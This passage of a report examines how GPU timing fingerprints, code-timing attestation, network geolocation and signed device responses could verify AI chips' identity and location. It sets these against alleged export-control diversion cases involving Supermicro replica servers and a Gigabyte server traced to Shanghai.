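| Higher temperature | Small changes in speed | No effect in DrawnApart between 26.4 and 37 °C |
| Restart | A different assignment of memory or tasks | Accuracy fell to 50.3% in one DrawnApart test |
| New clock or voltage setting | Different delays when counted in cycles | No controlled test |
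| Driver update | Different memory placement or SM numbering | No controlled test, but a browser update harmed DrawnApart |
| Switching on MIG | Some SMs become unavailable | Fan and colleagues observed this on an H200 |
| Memory repair | Different delays for some memory regions | No test |
| Ageing | Gradual drift | No test over the life of a GPU |

In the DrawnApart test, some computers' fingerprints stayed the same after a restart, but others changed considerably every time. This is the most worrying result, because servers restart routinely. The test used Intel processors with built-in graphics, and the browser added variation, so a data-centre GPU's fingerprint may be more stable. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether their H200 fingerprints survive restarts, transport or temperature changes.

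The L40's average delay for each SM hardly changed during an hour at full load. But a program trained to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time when the GPU was busy. After Alpay and Başaran trained it on measurements under load, its accuracy recovered to 91.4%. A tenant should therefore compare measurements taken in the same state, idle or busy.

The clock speed matters because the probe counts cycles rather than seconds. If a memory read takes 100 nanoseconds, the probe counts 249 cycles at 2.49 GHz but only 200 at 2 GHz. Comparing the patterns by correlation helps, because correlation doesn't change if all the delays shift by the same amount or stretch by the same factor. Correlation may not be enough if a new setting slows down the SMs but not the memory, since each delay depends partly on both.

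A driver update could change which physical memory a program receives, so that the same test reads different parts of the chip. Liu and colleagues found that this assignment stayed stable when they reset an A100 or H100, but they did not compare drivers. The closest result in DrawnApart is for browser updates, where a classifier trained on one major version of Chrome was about 90% accurate on that version and about 60% on the next. Training it on both versions brought the accuracy back to around 90%.

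Repairs could affect the timing pattern in very different ways. If a workshop moves a chip to another board, the pattern should largely move with it, as it did when Laor and colleagues swapped the processors. The Hopper repair that permanently disables a memory channel is more likely to change the pattern, because the GPU has to store some data elsewhere.

The longest laboratory test followed 21 computers for 24 days, and accuracy in Chrome declined slightly. That is too short to show much about how ageing affects a GPU that spends five years in a cluster.

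The tenant can enrol the GPU again after an approved driver update or repair, but the new fingerprint is only as trustworthy as the evidence that the GPU itself stayed the same. If the cloud company swapped the GPU during the same maintenance, the tenant would enrol the replacement. Measuring the GPU immediately before and after the update would leave less time for a swap. But if the timing pattern changed, the tenant still couldn't tell whether the driver update or a swap was responsible.

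### Replayed answers

A fixed fingerprint has another weakness: anyone who records it can replay it. Tee and Happel address this by making the fingerprint depend on a seed, a number that the verifier chooses. Before the GPU leaves the factory or its trusted owner, someone records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the GPU's answer with the recorded fingerprint. In tests on eight GPUs, 16 seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

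The seed has the same purpose as a nonce in signed attestation, but the verifier can use only seeds recorded in advance and should use each one only once, so the supply will eventually run out. The method also assumes that nobody can predict or simulate a GPU's answer quickly enough, which Tee and Happel say they have not yet shown.

A tenant who runs the probe has some protection, because the cloud company would have to interfere with the tenant's program or its results. An inspector who receives only a finished file has much less. The designers intend the certificate for cooperative hosts and acknowledge that a host can refuse to run the test. The certificate would help against false reports like those on io.net only if the marketplace could trust the measurements.

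### SAGE: timing the code instead of the chip

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) had already used timing to check GPUs in *SAGE*, but for a different purpose: to show that an A100 was running unmodified code. Hardware support for this on GPUs was only beginning to appear at the time.

In SAGE, a trusted program on the server's CPU sends a checking program and a set of random challenges to the GPU. The checking program calculates a checksum of its own code, starting from the challenges. If somebody has changed the code, the checksum should be wrong. An attacker could add instructions that produce the correct checksum, but these would take extra time. The trusted program therefore accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline.

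The checking program uses all of the SMs and as many of their registers as it can, so that any extra work is noticeable. Registers are the GPU's fastest storage and take about 4 cycles to access. Additional instructions would need some of those registers, so the GPU would have to move data from them to shared memory, which takes about 30 cycles to access.

SAGE doesn't identify individual GPUs. It relies on all A100s with the same settings taking the same time, whereas a fingerprint relies on small differences between them. A replacement A100 would therefore return the right checksum on time and pass. SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, because a faster GPU could do extra work before the deadline. The trusted program has to run in the same server, since delays on a long network connection could hide the extra work. That program uses SGX, an Intel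 technology that protects programs from the rest of the server, so SAGE still depends on a hardware manufacturer.

For a tenant with an A100, the two methods would complement each other, because SAGE can detect altered code and a fingerprint might detect a replaced chip. On newer GPUs that support signed attestation, the signature is better evidence of both the firmware and the chip's identity, so the tenant would need a fingerprint mainly as a second check.

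### Checking the location

The topology certificate also includes a rough check of the server's location. For the B200, 169 measuring points on the internet timed their connections to the server, and the results placed it within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out 11 false locations. The method can place a server in a region but not in a particular rack, and it is less precise where few measuring points are nearby. It locates only the server that answers the network requests, so the tenant still needs the fingerprint, or better evidence, to connect that server with a particular GPU.

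## Export-control inspections: serial numbers against physical servers

An inspector who doesn't trust a company's software can visit the building and read the labels on its servers. US officials do this to enforce export controls, which bar companies from sending the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. After a sale to another country, the Commerce Department can send inspectors to check that the buyer still has the goods. This is called a post-shipment verification.

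Prosecutors in a New York case allege that the defendants prepared a warehouse of replica servers for such a visit and had already used replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors.

### The count of 2,107 servers

The servers came from Supermicro, an American company that builds machines around NVIDIA GPUs. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors allege that many of them were then sent to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

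Supermicro's export-compliance team put some shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. It started one audit in late 2024, Fortune (2026) reported. Prosecutors allege that two Supermicro managers worked to get the holds lifted: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its orders.

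EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas, that the real servers had already gone to China, and that one auditor was away and staying with the buyer. The Justice Department mentions "thousands" of replicas at the buyer's storage sites but does not say how many of the 2,107 were replicas. If the allegations are true, the number in the audit record may still have been correct, because each replica would have been counted as a server.

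The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and another broker set out some of the same replicas and put serial-number labels on them and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. An inspector who compared the labels with the sales record would presumably have found the expected numbers.

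Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and the Justice Department published some of the images in March 2026. It did not explain at the time what first made investigators suspicious or what the Commerce inspectors concluded from their visit. Prosecutors described evidence from camera footage and encrypted messages, not from mismatched serial numbers. In December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department had been investigating for over a year, so the investigation had probably begun before the inspectors arrived.

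Electricity use would have been harder to fake than labels. An eight-GPU server of this kind can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running 2,107 of them would take roughly

2,107 × 10 kW ≈ 21 megawatts.

Servers in a warehouse use no power, and a buyer may have to wait for a data centre to be ready. But a company that spends $2.5 billion on servers and leaves thousands of them in boxes should be able to explain why. An auditor could have asked the landlord and the power company about the leases.

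### Admissions and allegations

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. The court will sentence him in September 2027.

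Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. A new indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026, adds a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese citizen and a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that he used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

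Sun's plea makes it much more likely that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove that Liaw, Chang or Shao took part. No jury has yet weighed the account of the August audit. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim of deception, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

### A server traced to Malaysia

In November 2026, serial numbers helped trace a server that had apparently reached China. Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, built by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, was in a Shanghai data centre. Its reporters had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. On 30 November, Gigabyte said the numbers matched a server it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte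 did not name the customer and said it didn't know how the server had reached China.

The serial numbers could be matched only because Chinese documents recorded them and Gigabyte had kept a list of what it sold to whom. Gigabyte's list alone showed an ordinary sale to Malaysia.

The match is also only as reliable as the documents. They list the server as being in Shanghai, but someone who wanted to borrow money against equipment they didn't have could copy real serial numbers into a list. This is plausible because Reuters had found central bank records in which companies linked to the same data centre used up to $270 million in computing equipment to secure financing. Gigabyte's match confirms only that the serial numbers belong to a real server. A visitor could confirm the server's location by having its GPUs produce a cryptographic signature on site.

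When it sells a server, the manufacturer records the serial number, the buyer and the delivery address, and normally hears nothing more unless the server needs a repair. The buyer can then resell the server, lease it, pledge it to a lender or move it to another country, and the serial number stays the same. The owner, the user and the company that houses the server may by then be three different parties, none of them in the manufacturer's records.

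The record also doesn't show when a later transfer took place. In 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted NVIDIA chips through resellers, in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Reuters could not determine whether the resellers had bought the servers before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Whether anybody had broken those rules could depend on the purchase date.

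Gigabyte's record identifies the Malaysian buyer, so investigators can now ask the buyer where this server went. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it says it will stop shipments if the buyer broke that agreement. But it also says it had already sent the buyer some smaller orders after the first one.

Checks before delivery can prevent the problem altogether. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice describes an order for servers supposedly going to Thailand. In February 2024, the company that made the chips for 600 of them tried and failed to verify the final user, and the sale was never completed. Two months later, one of the defendants allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming it as the final user. The chipmaker's own enquiry is the more useful of the two checks because a certificate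 is easy to sign.

### A live answer from each GPU

The replicas in the Supermicro case didn't work, so an inspector could have exposed any one of them by trying to switch it on. There would have been no need to test all 2,107. If only a tenth of them had been replicas, testing 29 chosen at random would have found at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%.

The inspector has to choose the servers, preferably by serial number from the manufacturer's sales record, because a host who chooses them can offer the ones that work. A few working machines are also weak evidence about the rest. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that in another case 74 of 130 servers went to China, which would have left 56 real ones to show visitors.

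A working server could still be the wrong one, carrying a label moved from another machine. A signed response from its GPUs would help detect this, because nobody can move a GPU's key to another machine along with the label. The indictment concerns H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, all of which can sign such responses.

Someone would still have to link the signatures to the labels by recording which GPUs went into which server. Supermicro or Gigabyte could do this during assembly and give the list directly to the inspectors. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight GPUs, the list would have 16,856 entries.

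The table compares the two checks, assuming that such a list exists.

| Situation | Label check | Signed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real server, running in the building | Matches | Valid |
| Replica with the expected label | Matches | None |
| Real server, switched off or in its box | Matches | None until somebody connects it |
| Real server abroad, replica in its place | Matches | Valid if somebody relays the request |
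| Real GPU with another brand's label | Doesn't match | Valid, and identifies an NVIDIA GPU |
| Server that is on nobody's list | Nothing to compare | Nobody asks |

In the relabelling case, according to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that a Houston warehouse removed NVIDIA's markings from real GPUs and applied the label of a brand that doesn't exist. Putting a false label on real hardware is the reverse of the alleged deception in the Supermicro case. In either case, a signed answer from the device would show whether it was a real NVIDIA GPU.

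Servers that are switched off are the most common difficulty. Honest buyers also keep servers in storage, as spares or while they wait for a building. If 2% of the 16,856 GPUs were not reporting for such reasons, the inspector would have to account for about 337, which is manageable. In the alleged scheme, nearly all of them might have been not reporting, which alone would have justified a visit.

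A reply from a GPU elsewhere is more dangerous because the check appears to succeed. The signature doesn't show where the GPU is, and network timing can only narrow its location to a region. During a visit, the inspector can take a simpler approach by disconnecting the server from every network and sending the request from their own laptop, so that only the GPUs in that server can answer.

Neither check covers hardware that was never enrolled. The servers in the New York case allegedly went to China soon after delivery, so they might never have run the buyer's monitoring software. In that case, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which was optional at the time, would have had no record of them and could not have reported them missing. Manufacturers could avoid this by enrolling every GPU before it leaves the factory and expecting its first response by a set date. This would still miss GPUs sold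 before the scheme began and those bought through resellers who kept poor records.

### Proposals to require location checks

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make such checks compulsory. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a way of verifying the location of controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have to report if they learned that chips had been diverted. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification.

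On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, EconoTimes reported. Officials can use the licensing process to examine the buyer before the sale, but not to find out where the chips are a year later.

Supporters of location checks argue that the government should find out about a diverted chip while it can still act. The Gigabyte case supports this argument, since the company learned from journalists where its server had apparently gone, about a year after shipping it. There are also few inspectors, and they could use a list of GPUs that have stopped responding, or that respond from the wrong region, to decide which warehouses to visit first.

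In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors built into hardware would give hackers and hostile governments a flaw to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He had no objection to optional software that the owner controls. His argument is strong against a switch that lets an outsider disable a GPU, but weaker against a check that only requires the GPU to sign a number, which NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already do. Privacy is a better objection to such a check, because a customer may not want a foreign government to know where its computers are.

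NVIDIA also called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A spokesperson had earlier called diversion "a losing proposition" because NVIDIA gives no service or support for diverted systems, Parameter reported. But some buyers, who allegedly accounted for much of a $2.5 billion order, seem to have thought these systems were worth buying. The total is hard to estimate because counts include only the shipments that are discovered.

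The report that prompted NVIDIA's October comment also shows the limits of examining a network from outside. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 NVIDIA B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but couldn't establish where they physically were.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, University of Oxford, April 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables instead of listing its devices. Equipment on every external link hashes all the data going in and out, and the operator keeps the original data. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the auditor. Both sides can observe the hashes through passive optical splitters, so neither has to trust the other's processors.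 The equipment doesn't need to know which GPUs did the work, so a swapped board or a false serial number wouldn't affect the check. The design is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, not to stop the work itself. It also depends on physical monitoring to make sure that no other connection exists. The paper leaves undeclared hardware outside its scope, so GPUs in a building that no inspector knows about would escape this check as well.
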